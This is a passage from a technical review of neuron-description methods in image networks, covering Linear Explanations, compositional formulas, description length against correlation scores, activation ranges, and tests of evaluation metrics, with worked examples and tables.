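The first concept may also be added by chance. ImageNet's validation split in this setup has 5,000 images. With that many images, if a neuron is unrelated to all the concepts, its correlation with a given concept will still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A tolerance of 0.02 is only 1.4 times that, so with ten independent candidates, the chance that at least one passes is a little over 50%. A length of one is therefore weak evidence that the concept describes the neuron, unless the correlation is well above 0.02.

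### Three examples

Oikarinen and Weng chart the activity of two neurons from the last block of layers in ResNet-50. They divide the range from zero to each neuron's highest activation into eight equal bands and plot the classes of the images in each band. The top bands contain far fewer images than the lower ones.

Neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng call it mostly monosemantic. Whether its description should have one concept or several depends on what the description is for. "Bird" conveys the meaning but predicts the same activation for every bird. A list of different birds with different weights can predict more of the variation, and the search adds concepts to the list whenever they raise the score by at least 0.02.

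Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Its label-based description starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Methods that use only the strongest activations miss the dogs. Oikarinen and Weng want to keep these weaker responses because they found that most of a neuron's effect on the network's output comes from outside its top activations.

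The first three concepts in this description all belong to the snow role, so the number of concepts is not the number of roles. Oikarinen and Weng say that what a neuron does at different levels is sometimes completely unrelated, but these two roles may be related. Dog sleds are an ImageNet class, and a neuron that helps to recognise them would have a reason to respond to both snow and dogs.

For the third example, neuron 1541 in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model), the method returned a single concept. Oikarinen and Weng describe the neuron as extremely monosemantic, and judge the concept to be more accurate than the one from CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that gives every neuron one concept. A variable length is supposed to produce this result, but the evidence that the neuron has one meaning comes from looking at the images that activate it. The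 length alone is not enough evidence, since a neuron that had passed the tolerance once by luck would also get one concept.

### Weighted sums or logical formulas?

Oikarinen and Weng use weighted sums instead of formulas built with AND, OR and NOT for two main reasons. A weighted sum can predict how active a neuron is, while a formula needs a threshold that turns the activation into a yes or no. Weighted sums are also much faster to search for.

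The first reason is sound. Suppose the cat-and-car neuron's activations on the same six images are instead 6 for each cat, 2 for the car and 0 for the rest. "Cat" alone has a correlation of 0.96 with these activations. "Cat OR car" has a correlation of only 0.87, because it treats the weak response to the car as equal to the response to cats. The weighted sum 6 × cat + 2 × car has a correlation of 1.

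But the weights are part of the description too. With two decimal places, a weight between 0 and 10 has about a thousand possible values, so writing it down takes about 10 bits, as many as naming a concept from a list of 1,024. Choosing one of three operators to join a concept to a formula takes under 2 bits. A weighted list of three concepts is therefore much longer in bits than a formula of three concepts, even though both have the same length in concepts.

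The argument about speed was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Linear Explanations takes about 4 seconds per neuron on one graphics processor, plus half an hour to run SigLIP on the images once. La Rosa and Gilpin timed three versions of beam search on units of a ResNet, looking for formulas of three concepts. The times are in seconds per unit:

| Search | 25 concepts, no overlap | 847 concepts, no overlap | 1,198 concepts, frequent overlap |
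|---|---|---|---|
| Original beam search (2020) | 2.8 | 450 | 5,929 |
| La Rosa and colleagues' version (2023) | 10 | 38 | 102 |
| La Rosa and Gilpin's version | 0.2 | 12 | 123 |

In the 847-concept setting, La Rosa and Gilpin's version took less than half a minute per unit, even with formulas of 20 concepts. The comparison with Linear Explanations is rough because the machines differ, and because beam search compares the neuron with every concept pixel by pixel, while Linear Explanations uses one average activation per image. Comparing pixels takes more computation but captures location. Oikarinen and Weng list the lack of location information as a limitation of their method, mainly for earlier layers, and say that it could use pixels too, with more computation.

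Oikarinen and Weng also compare their descriptions with those of La Rosa and colleagues, whose separate formulas for five ranges of activation use 15 concepts per neuron in total. They find this hard to understand and believe that weighted sums are about as complete and much simpler, but they didn't test this. Their experiments compare against Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect and MILAN (which writes a phrase about the most strongly activating images). These methods all give a single concept or phrase per neuron, so the results don't show whether a weighted sum describes a neuron better than a formula of the same length.

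Formulas clearly describe some neurons better than weighted sums do. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 for a white table and 0 for a brown table, a white wall and a brown wall. The formula "white AND table" has a correlation of 1 with these four activations. The best weighted sum gives "white" and "table" equal weights and has a correlation of 0.82, because it also predicts some activation for the brown table and the white wall.

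### Can a weighted sum express "A but not B"?

In principle a weighted sum can exclude a concept by giving it a negative weight. Suppose that a neuron responds to dogs unless there is snow:

| Image | Activation | "dog" | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a garden | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog on a beach | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog in snow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Snowy field | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 0 | 0 | 0 |

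"Dog" alone has a correlation of 0.71. The best weighted sum of both concepts is 2.67 × dog − 2 × snow + 0.67, with a correlation of 0.87. The sum doesn't reach 1 because it predicts a lower activation for the snowy field than for the tree, when both are 0. "Dog AND NOT snow" has a correlation of 1.

The greedy search would probably not find even the weighted sum. It ranks concepts from the most positive weight to the most negative, and the first regression gives most concepts a weight of zero, so concepts with negative weights come after all of those. With ten candidates per round and at most ten rounds, the search can test at most 100 of the roughly 8,400 concepts, and it would end long before it reached "snow". A concept can still get a negative weight after refitting, but only if it ranked high enough to be a candidate. Ranking concepts by the absolute value of their weights would fix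 this.

Activations can also hide the concepts that suppress a neuron. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that become less active when a certain concept is present. A network can produce such a neuron by giving it a positive weight from a unit that detects concept A and a negative weight from a unit that detects concept B. Many networks then replace negative sums with zero. Hesse and colleagues point out that Linear Explanations uses the activations after this step, so a concept that suppresses the neuron looks the same as one that has no effect on it. In the table above, the snowy field and the tree both have an activation of 0. The suppression shows up only in the image with both a dog and snow, and a dataset may contain few images like that.

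Suppression seems to be common. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated each channel most, pasted a small patch into a random corner and measured the activation again. In VGG19, an older image network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with patches chosen because they activate the channel least. In ResNet-50, they found channels that respond to one breed of dog and are suppressed by features of another, for example Border Collies and Leonbergers.

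Formulas with AND NOT don't reliably capture this either. Hesse and colleagues tested VGG19 channels whose formulas, generated by Mu and Andreas's method, excluded a concept. When they pasted a patch showing that concept into the picture, the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for a random patch on the same channels. They conclude that AND NOT records where a neuron and a concept don't overlap, which doesn't mean that the concept suppresses the neuron. But the test doesn't quite match what the formulas describe. "Water AND NOT blue" excludes water that is itself blue, and a blue patch in the corner of the picture doesn't change the water's colour. When Mu and Andreas recoloured the water itself, the network's prediction changed.

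If the search can subtract concepts, it could describe a neuron that responds to every breed of dog except spaniels with two concepts, "dog − spaniel". If it can use only positive weights, it may return "dog", which wrongly includes spaniels, or list the other breeds one by one until their gains fall below the tolerance. The description is then too short or too long, so its length doesn't reflect the number of meanings.

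## What do average length and correlation show when they are reported together?

A description can be too short or too long for its neuron. Over a layer of thousands of neurons, some of these errors may cancel out, so an average length might still be informative. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* gives the average length and average correlation score of its descriptions for the second-to-last layer of five networks. The tolerance is 0.02 throughout, and these are the results with SigLIP:

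| Network | Training data | Average length | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4.68 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 4.25 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 6.08 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 1.82 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet | 1.51 | 0.218 |

CIFAR-100 is a dataset of tiny photographs in 100 classes, and the last two networks are vision transformers.

Few other papers report both average length and correlation. *LINE* scores one concept per neuron, and La Rosa and Gilpin set a maximum of three. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) and its later version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), report both, but for linear explanations of variable length they repeat the 2024 results (with 4.66 instead of 4.68 for ResNet-50). Their new results are scores for one-concept descriptions and for other methods.

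### Longer descriptions tend to score higher

If short descriptions were a sign of neurons that are easy to describe, the networks with the shortest descriptions should have the highest scores. The table looks more like the opposite. Its two columns of numbers have a correlation of 0.88 with each other, although five networks are too few to prove much. The layers of ResNet-50 follow the same pattern (layer1 is the group of layers closest to the image):

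| Part of ResNet-50 | Average length | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 3.32 | 0.231 |
| layer2 | 3.22 | 0.218 |
| layer3 | 3.69 | 0.265 |
| layer4 | 4.68 | 0.377 |

Sorting the layers by average length or by average correlation gives the same order. The longer descriptions in layer4 could mean that its neurons have more meanings than those in layer1. Oikarinen and Weng give two other reasons for the low correlations in the early layers: what these neurons do is harder to put into words, and the simulator can't predict where in an image a neuron is active. A layer1 neuron's description may therefore have three concepts because the neuron has few meanings, or because adding others didn't raise the correlation enough.

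This problem is smaller when two networks have similar scores. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.028 in average correlation, yet ResNet-50 has more than twice as many concepts per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng give different explanations for the short descriptions in the transformers and the long ones in VGG-16.

### VGG-16: long descriptions that fit well

VGG-16 has both the longest descriptions and the highest correlation scores. Its last convolutional layer gives nearly the same result, with an average of 6.07 concepts and a correlation of 0.543. Oikarinen and Weng conclude that these neurons are polysemantic. Their argument is stronger than one based on length alone because the descriptions also predict the neurons' activations on new images fairly well.

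Their examples make it plausible. With labels, the description of one VGG-16 neuron lists trees, large natural outdoor scenes, rays (the fish), porcupines, elephants and aquatic mammals. With SigLIP, it lists sea, trees, porcupine and elephant. It is hard to think of one meaning that covers both porcupines and the sea, though they might share a colour or texture in such small photographs.

It is harder to say that VGG-16 is more polysemantic than the other networks, because its descriptions come from a different dataset. Each class makes up 1% of the images in CIFAR-100 but 0.1% in ImageNet. A neuron's response to a common class accounts for more of its variance, so that class passes the tolerance more easily.

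Suppose a hypothetical neuron responds to six classes, each of which raises its activation by twice the standard deviation of its background noise. If each class makes up 0.1% of the images, a description with all six has a correlation of 0.15. Adding a third concept to the description would raise the correlation by slightly less than 0.02, so the search stops at two. If each class makes up 1% of the images, the correlation with all six is 0.43, and the search keeps them all. The description is three times as long when the classes are more common, even though the neuron responds to them in the same way.

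The average scores of the five networks fit this pattern. They are highest for CIFAR-100, next highest for Places365, which has 365 classes, and lowest for the three networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that class frequency is responsible. One could test this by training the same architecture on two datasets, or by describing one network's neurons with a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

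### The transformers: two kinds of short description

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the transformers' neurons are "more bimodal". Some are monosemantic and easy to describe, others are very hard to interpret, and both kinds get short descriptions. As evidence, they report correlations above 0.9 in some transformer neurons, which they didn't see in the convolutional networks (the two ResNets and VGG-16).

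The paper doesn't give the distribution of the scores, but its width can be estimated from the margin reported with each average. This margin appears to be the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of neurons. For ResNet-50, the margin is 0.002 with 2,048 neurons, so the standard deviation is about $0.002 \times \sqrt{2048} \approx 0.09$. For ViT-B/16, it is 0.005 with 3,072 neurons, which gives about 0.28. These figures are rough because the margins have only one significant digit, but rounding can't explain the difference between the two models. Most ResNet-50 neurons must have scores fairly close to 0.38, while the scores in ViT-B/16 vary about three times as much.

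Human ratings lead to a similar estimate. *Beyond Top Activations* asked people which images contained the concept in a neuron's one-concept description, for 100 neurons from each network. When the ratings were combined with SigLIP's estimates, the standard errors were 0.008 for ResNet-50 and 0.021 for ViT-B/16, which correspond to standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.21.

The transformer has a much wider mix of well and badly described neurons. It is less clear whether they form two separate groups, because the average and standard deviation could be the same if most neurons scored near zero and progressively fewer had scores closer to 0.9.

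The spread in correlation also affects which network looks better described. The average share of variance explained (the squared correlation) equals the square of the average correlation plus the square of the standard deviation, which is about 15% for ResNet-50 and 20% for ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 therefore has the higher average share of variance explained, with fewer than half as many concepts, even though ResNet-50 has the higher average correlation.

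Some of the transformers' badly described neurons are dead, which means they are never noticeably active. Oikarinen and Weng count a neuron as dead if its activation stays below 0.01 on every image in the probing dataset. By this definition, 5.3% of the neurons in ViT-B/16 and 6.6% in ViT-L/32 are dead, compared with none in the convolutional networks. (In a third transformer, ViT-L/16, every neuron in the last block was dead, so they left it out of the main results.)

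Dead neurons explain little of the pattern. Excluding them raises the average correlation from 0.349 to 0.363 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.218 to 0.225 for ViT-L/32. Even if all the dead neurons in ViT-B/16 had empty descriptions, the average length of the others would be only 1.92. Most of the neurons with low scores must therefore be active ones that the concepts don't capture.

### Two layers with the same averages

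Even if a paper gave the full range of scores and the full range of lengths, it could still leave out which scores belong to which lengths. Here are two invented layers with ten neurons each:

| | Layer X | Layer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Five neurons | 1 concept, correlation 0.8 | 1 concept, correlation 0.2 |
| The other five | 5 concepts, correlation 0.2 | 5 concepts, correlation 0.8 |
| Average | 3 concepts, correlation 0.5 | 3 concepts, correlation 0.5 |

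Half of layer X looks monosemantic, and nobody understands the other half very well. In layer Y, people understand only the neurons with five concepts, and the short descriptions explain little. Yet the two layers have the same number of neurons at each length and at each score, so their averages are the same, and separate charts of length and score would look identical for both layers. Only a chart that plots each neuron's length against its score would show the difference.

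An average can also hide a small group of neurons that researchers care about. In OpenAI's study of GPT-2 XL, for example, the average score was low, but over 1,000 neurons had very good descriptions. Someone looking for neurons to study in detail needs that count.

### What do the concepts after the first one add?

Average length is easier to interpret if one knows how good a single concept would have been. Oikarinen and colleagues published one-concept scores for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and for several other methods. The scores below all come from simulation with the same SigLIP model:

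| Method | Concepts | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 1 | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear explanation, SigLIP | 4.68 / 1.82 on average | 0.377 | 0.349 |
| Linear explanation, labels | 1 | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Linear explanation, labels | 4.37 / 1.97 on average | 0.292 | 0.324 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 1 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Bykov and colleagues' formulas | 1 | 0.187 | 0.134 |
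| Bykov and colleagues' formulas | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Mu and Andreas's formulas | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| La Rosa and colleagues' formulas | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |

Neurons in the transformer, ViT-B/16, have a higher average score than those in ResNet-50 when each description is limited to one concept, but a lower one when the length can vary. In the SigLIP version, a single concept reaches 85% of the final correlation for ViT-B/16 but only 64% for ResNet-50, and the percentages are almost the same with labels. This is good evidence that the extra concepts make the descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons substantially more accurate, and that one concept captures most of what can be described in the average transformer neuron. It doesn't establish that the ResNet-50 neurons have several *unrelated* meanings, since the extra concepts might be different breeds of dog.

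The transformer's lead at one concept is less certain when people judge the images. In the human study, three raters looked at 180 images for each description. The average correlation based on the ratings alone was 0.126 for ResNet-50 and 0.102 for ViT-B/16, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers started from SigLIP's estimates and updated them with the ratings, ViT-B/16 scored higher, at 0.245 compared with 0.180 for ResNet-50.

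Either could be closer to the truth. SigLIP also chose the concepts, so scoring with it may favour them. But raters' mistakes lower the correlation most for descriptions of rare things. In an earlier test, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters were wrong about 13% of the time. With one rater per image and that error rate, a perfect description of a yes-or-no neuron would have a correlation of about 0.55 if the concept were in one image in ten, but only 0.07 if it were in one in a thousand. If the transformer's best neurons respond to single ImageNet classes, these mistakes would give even good descriptions of them low correlations.

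The last rows of the table show that more concepts don't guarantee a higher correlation. La Rosa and colleagues' descriptions have 15 concepts but a lower correlation than one concept from CLIP-Dissect. Weighted sums have much higher correlations than these longer descriptions, but the comparison is uneven. Weighted sums are fitted to predict activations, while the formulas maximise overlap. The formulas of Mu and Andreas and of La Rosa and colleagues also use a concept set with few animal species, which ImageNet neurons often respond to. Both methods expect a grid of activations, which these ViT-B/16 neurons don't have.

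Lengthening Bykov and colleagues' formulas from one concept to three raises the correlation score on ResNet-50 and lowers it on ViT-B/16. Their search maximises AUC, so an added concept can raise AUC but lower the correlation.

### Is a variable length better than a fixed one?

These are Oikarinen and Weng's scores for ResNet-50 with greedy search (variable length) and without it (the top four or five concepts for every neuron):

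| Concept source | Variable length | Top four | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.292 (4.37 concepts) | 0.296 | 0.314 |
| SigLIP | 0.377 (4.68 concepts) | 0.355 | 0.377 |

The three approaches use different numbers of concepts, but we can estimate what a fixed length would score with the same average number as variable length by interpolating linearly between the top-four and top-five scores. With SigLIP, the estimate is about 0.370 at 4.68 concepts, and variable length scores less than 0.01 higher. With labels, the estimate is about 0.303 at 4.37 concepts, and variable length scores 0.01 lower.

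That second result is odd, because variable length should have an advantage. Suppose a fifth concept raises the correlation by 0.01 for one neuron and 0.04 for another. Dropping it from the first neuron's description and adding one to the second's keeps the average length the same and raises the average correlation. A method that uses the same stopping tolerance for every neuron effectively makes such trades.

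The likely reason is that the two approaches also choose their concepts differently. The greedy search permanently rejects any concept that fails once, while the top-four and top-five lists come straight from the regression. When the search uses labels, it also relies on them to decide when to stop, but SigLIP does the scoring. Oikarinen and Weng mention "leporid", a category that contains rabbits, as a label that the simulator can't easily interpret from its name. Adding "leporid" might raise the correlation enough for the search to keep it, but do little for the final score. Running the same greedy search with exactly four or five concepts for every neuron would isolate the effect of variable length.

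The table also helps explain why the average lengths are between four and five. Going from the top four concepts to the top five adds 0.022 with SigLIP and 0.017 with labels. The tolerance is 0.02, so the average neuron is near the cutoff for adding another concept. With a lower tolerance, many neurons would get more concepts, and the layer's average description would be longer.

Variable length therefore doesn't make descriptions of ResNet-50 neurons much more accurate for their size. The remaining argument for it is that length reflects a neuron's complexity. Oikarinen and Weng support this with individual examples but don't compare length with human judgements across many neurons. The gain in accuracy might be larger for the transformers, but they ran the comparison only on ResNet-50. Descriptions of ViT-B/16 neurons average 1.82 concepts, so giving every neuron five would add more than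 three per neuron, and most of these would presumably have failed the tolerance.

### The same neurons with different concepts

The average length can change a lot when the concepts come from SigLIP instead of labels, even though the neurons and the tolerance stay the same:

| Neurons | Length, labels | Length, SigLIP | Correlation, labels | Correlation, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.60 | 6.08 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
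| ResNet-18 | 4.70 | 4.25 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| ResNet-50, layer4 | 4.37 | 4.68 | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-50, layer1 | 1.98 | 3.32 | 0.101 | 0.231 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.97 | 1.82 | 0.324 | 0.349 |

ResNet-18 has longer descriptions than layer4 of ResNet-50 when the concepts come from labels, but shorter ones when they come from SigLIP. A ranking of the two networks by how polysemantic they are would therefore depend on the source of the concepts.

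For VGG-16, SigLIP gives shorter descriptions than the labels do, and they fit better, perhaps because its larger vocabulary has concepts closer to what the neurons respond to. For layer1 of ResNet-50, its descriptions are longer and also fit better. The labels there are ImageNet classes and broader categories, which are of little use for the simple visual patterns that early layers tend to detect. SigLIP's list also includes words for colours and textures, so more useful concepts are available and more of them pass the tolerance.

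The labels for layer1 of ResNet-50 and for the ViT-B/16 neurons have almost the same average length (1.98 and 1.97), but their average correlations are 0.10 and 0.32. Judged by length alone, the two sets of neurons would seem equally simple.

Replacing labels with SigLIP changes both how a concept is judged to be in an image and which concepts are available. Oikarinen and Weng partly separate these effects for layer4. With SigLIP and only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average correlation is 0.338, compared with 0.292 for labels, which cover the same classes and broader categories as well. Using the full list of about 8,400 concepts raises it to 0.377. A list of the 20,000 most common English words gives 0.356, possibly because it lacks some of the precise class names. Oikarinen and Weng don't report description lengths for the 1,000-name and 20,000-word lists, so it isn't known how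 much the vocabulary alone changes the length.

Including one broad concept in the concept set can make a description much shorter. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 1 for ten species of bird and 0 for everything else, with each species appearing in 0.1% of the images. If those are the only birds in the dataset and the concept set contains "bird", the description needs one concept to reach a correlation of 1. Without "bird", the search has to list the species. One species gives a correlation of 0.31, five give 0.71, and all ten give 1. Each added species raises the correlation by more than a tolerance of 0.02, so the search keeps all ten. The description is then ten times as long, even though the neuron still has one meaning.

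Something similar happens with a real VGG-16 neuron. Its label-based description is "fruit and vegetables", "bowl" and "flowers", while its SigLIP description is "fruit", "neonate", "tulip", "bowl" and "rose". CIFAR-100 has a category for flowers, so the label-based description covers tulips and roses with one concept, while the SigLIP description lists them separately. The other extra concept, "neonate", may be a further meaning or a mistake. A researcher who compared only the lengths, three and five, could not tell that one added concept came from splitting "flowers" and the other from adding "neonate".

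Some methods try to find broad words automatically. In *LINE*, a language model proposes new concepts based on the ones that have already scored well, so it can go from "strawberry" and "cherry" to "red fruit". After the last round, it proposes a more general concept that summarises the best three. An image generator makes pictures of each proposal, and the method returns the concept whose pictures activate the neuron most on average. This score does little to reward a concept for covering more of what activates the neuron. If strawberries activate a neuron more than cherries do, "strawberry" can beat "red fruit" even though it excludes cherries.

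La Rosa and Gilpin let the user supply several lists of concepts at different levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours. The search can combine concepts from all the lists and choose the level that best matches the neuron. Their formulas have at most three concepts, so a useful broad concept may improve the fit or make room for another concept without shortening the formula.

### What to publish with the averages

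The most useful addition would be a file listing the length and correlation of every neuron's description. This would take almost no extra work, because the search has already computed the lengths and the scoring has already computed the correlations. Readers could then determine whether the transformer neurons form two groups and compare description lengths among neurons with similar scores.

Papers should also give the average correlation at each length, from one concept up to the maximum. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) does this for a related problem, explaining a model's outputs with a set of concepts. It found that some methods did not improve as the number of concepts grew, while MCD and HU-MCD improved and eventually levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful to the model with few concepts and MCD with many, so a comparison at one length would have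 missed the change in ranking. The ranking of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 also changes between one concept and variable length, and a full curve would show the length at which this happens.

The curve would make the choice of tolerance less important, because readers could see how much each extra concept added and pick their own stopping point. A paper that gives only the average length needs to state the tolerance, the maximum length, the probing dataset, the concept set and the source of the concept labels. Repeating the search with a second concept set that has more broad categories would indicate how much of the length comes from the vocabulary. For linear explanations, which take about four seconds per neuron, repeating the search for all 2,048 neurons in layer4 of ResNet-50 would take a little over two hours on one graphics processor.

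## What does a short description leave out, and which scores notice?

A description may be short because the neuron is simple, or because the description misses part of what the neuron does. It can miss the inputs that activate the neuron only weakly. It can also be too narrow or too broad, like "dog" or "animal" for a neuron that responds to pets. Some popular scores barely change when a description has one of these faults, so a method that relies on them can give a polysemantic neuron a one-word description and a nearly perfect score.

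### How much do weak activations matter?

Many methods describe a neuron using only the images that activate it most. MILAN uses the top 15 and CLIP-Dissect the top 100. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* introduces a measure, Top Impact, of how much of a neuron's effect comes from these images.

Oikarinen and Weng set the activation of one ResNet-50 channel to zero and run the network on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they record the change in accuracy and the change in loss, which is higher when the network gives the correct class a lower probability. They express both as fractions of the network's totals and average them, with signs chosen so that the impact $I_i$ on image $i$ is positive if the neuron helped. Top Impact is the share of the total impact that falls on the most strongly activating images:

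$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }\beta} |I_i|}{\sum_{i} |I_i|}$$

Here $\beta$ is the fraction of images included. The absolute values mean that helping and harming count equally. If every image mattered equally, the top 10% of images would carry 10% of the impact. These are the averages over the network's channels:

| Images included | All layers | First layer | layer4 |
|---|---|---|---|
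| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% (1,000 images) | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% (5,000 images) | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% (25,000 images) | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

An image in the top 0.2% has about 7.6 times the impact of an average image, but these images are so few that they account for only 1.5% of the total impact. A description that fits the top 100 images perfectly could therefore be wrong about nearly everything else the neuron does.

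These figures probably overstate how much a description needs to cover, because setting an activation to zero also removes any constant part. The description of the lemur neuron has a constant of 0.44, so setting that neuron to zero changes what the next layer receives even for a photograph with no lemur, drink or other mammal. This change counts towards Top Impact, but adding a concept to the description wouldn't capture it.

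Another test in the same paper avoids most of this problem by using the neuron's average activation as the baseline. Oikarinen and Weng replace the neuron's real activations with those predicted from its description, and measure how much the network's loss changes. The ablation score is 0 if the predictions do no better than the average activation, and 1 if they leave the loss unchanged. In layer4 of ResNet-50, linear explanations with SigLIP, which are fitted to the whole range of activations, have an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.022 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.014 for MILAN. Their score is more than three times that of the best alternative, but they still fall far short of reproducing the neuron's effect.

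### A separate formula for each range

One way to cover weaker activations is to describe them separately. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method by La Rosa and colleagues, uses k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby numbers, to split a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, it counts the unit as active only on pixels whose activation falls in that range, and searches for the three-concept formula with the highest IoU.

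Here are the results for the last layer of ResNet-18. A formula counts as "unspecialised" if it is one of a few very general formulas that come up repeatedly, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

| Range | Average IoU | Unspecialised formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The range with the highest IoU has the least informative formulas. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks, it returned these general formulas for every range, so the search seems to find them when activations are unrelated to the concepts. A high IoU can easily arise by chance if both the range and the formula cover many pixels. For example, if a range contains a third of all pixels and an unrelated formula is true of half of all pixels, both apply to a sixth of the pixels and at least one applies to two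 thirds, which gives an IoU of 0.25.

The percentages in the table add up to about 1.3 unspecialised formulas per unit, so around four of the 15 concepts in a typical description give almost no information about the unit. Leaving out these formulas would partly address Oikarinen and Weng's complaint that the descriptions are hard to understand, and would also make description length vary between units.

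The middle ranges contain most of what a description of the top activations would miss. Unit 455 responds to streets in every range, in more specific settings as the activation rises, but unit 368 responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Mu and Andreas had judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic. They warn that this judgement is subjective. Their criterion is also stricter, because a unit counts as having one meaning only if all five formulas are related. The result depends on whether "black OR blue OR grey" counts as another meaning.

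In language models, different topics also tend to activate the same neuron by different amounts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded activations on texts with known topics, such as news stories about sport or business. Each neuron's activations for a given topic form a roughly bell-shaped curve. The curves for different topics overlap little in the neurons that a topic activates most, and overlap more in early layers and in neurons that respond weakly.

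To test whether these ranges matter to the model, they set activations to zero only within 2.5 standard deviations of one topic's average. They compared this with setting the same neurons to zero on every input. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, on the topic they were trying to erase and on the other topics:

| Model and dataset | What they set to zero | Target topic | Other topics |
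|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | Whole neurons | 81 | 15 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | One range | 78 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | Whole neurons | 93 | 66 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | One range | 94 | 48 |

The ranges are well separated in GPT-2 but clearly not in Llama, where erasing one topic still lowers the others by 48 points. This may be partly because Haider and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-2, but not Llama, to classify these topics, and such training favors keeping the topics apart.

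If topics have separate activation ranges, a description of the top activations covers only the topic with the highest range. A plain list of topics is more complete, and a weighted list also shows which topic activates the neuron most.

### Too narrow or too broad

A description can also be wrong about where a neuron's response begins and ends. The six-image example of the "pet" neuron, which is active on two dogs and a cat but not on three other animals, shows both ways this can happen. Precision is the share of inputs matching the description that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of inputs activating the neuron that match the description. (Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the concept as the truth and the neuron as the prediction.)

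| Description | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The descriptions "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision, and "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall. Only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than all three.

Human studies often measure recall because it requires labels only for the images that activate a neuron most, not for the thousands of others. Researchers show people these images and ask whether the description fits them. People who saw only the two dogs and the cat would agree that "animal" fits all three.

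### Testing the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that any score should pass. They start with neurons whose correct concept is known, or at least with the best concept available for each neuron, and do the following:

1. Score the neuron against the correct concept's list of ones and zeros.
2. For the Missing Labels Test, change each 1 in the list to a 0 with a probability of one half. The description is now too narrow. For the Extra Labels Test, change randomly chosen zeros to ones until there are about twice as many ones as before. The description is now too broad.
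3. Score the neuron again with the altered list. The score should fall by more than 0.001, on a scale where the lowest possible score is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. Repeat this for many neurons and count how often the score falls.

They ran both tests on real neurons from image and language models, and on ideal neurons whose activations match a concept exactly. A score passes if it falls for more than 90% of neurons each time. Five of the 18 scores passed, 11 failed and two were borderline. The table shows how often 12 of them fell on real neurons:

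| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Too narrow |
| AUC | 53% | 100% | Too narrow |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Too narrow |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Too broad |
| Reversed AUC | 95% | 59% | Too broad |
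| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Too broad |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Both |

Several of these need a definition:

- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks descriptions in the same order as IoU.
- Cosine similarity is the correlation formula without first subtracting the averages.
- AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It averages precision over different cutoffs for how well an input has to match the description.
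- Mean activation difference is the average activation on inputs that match the description, minus the average on all other inputs.
- Reversed AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen activating input matches the description better than a randomly chosen input that doesn't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues call this one simply "AUC".
- Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the neuron and the description agree.

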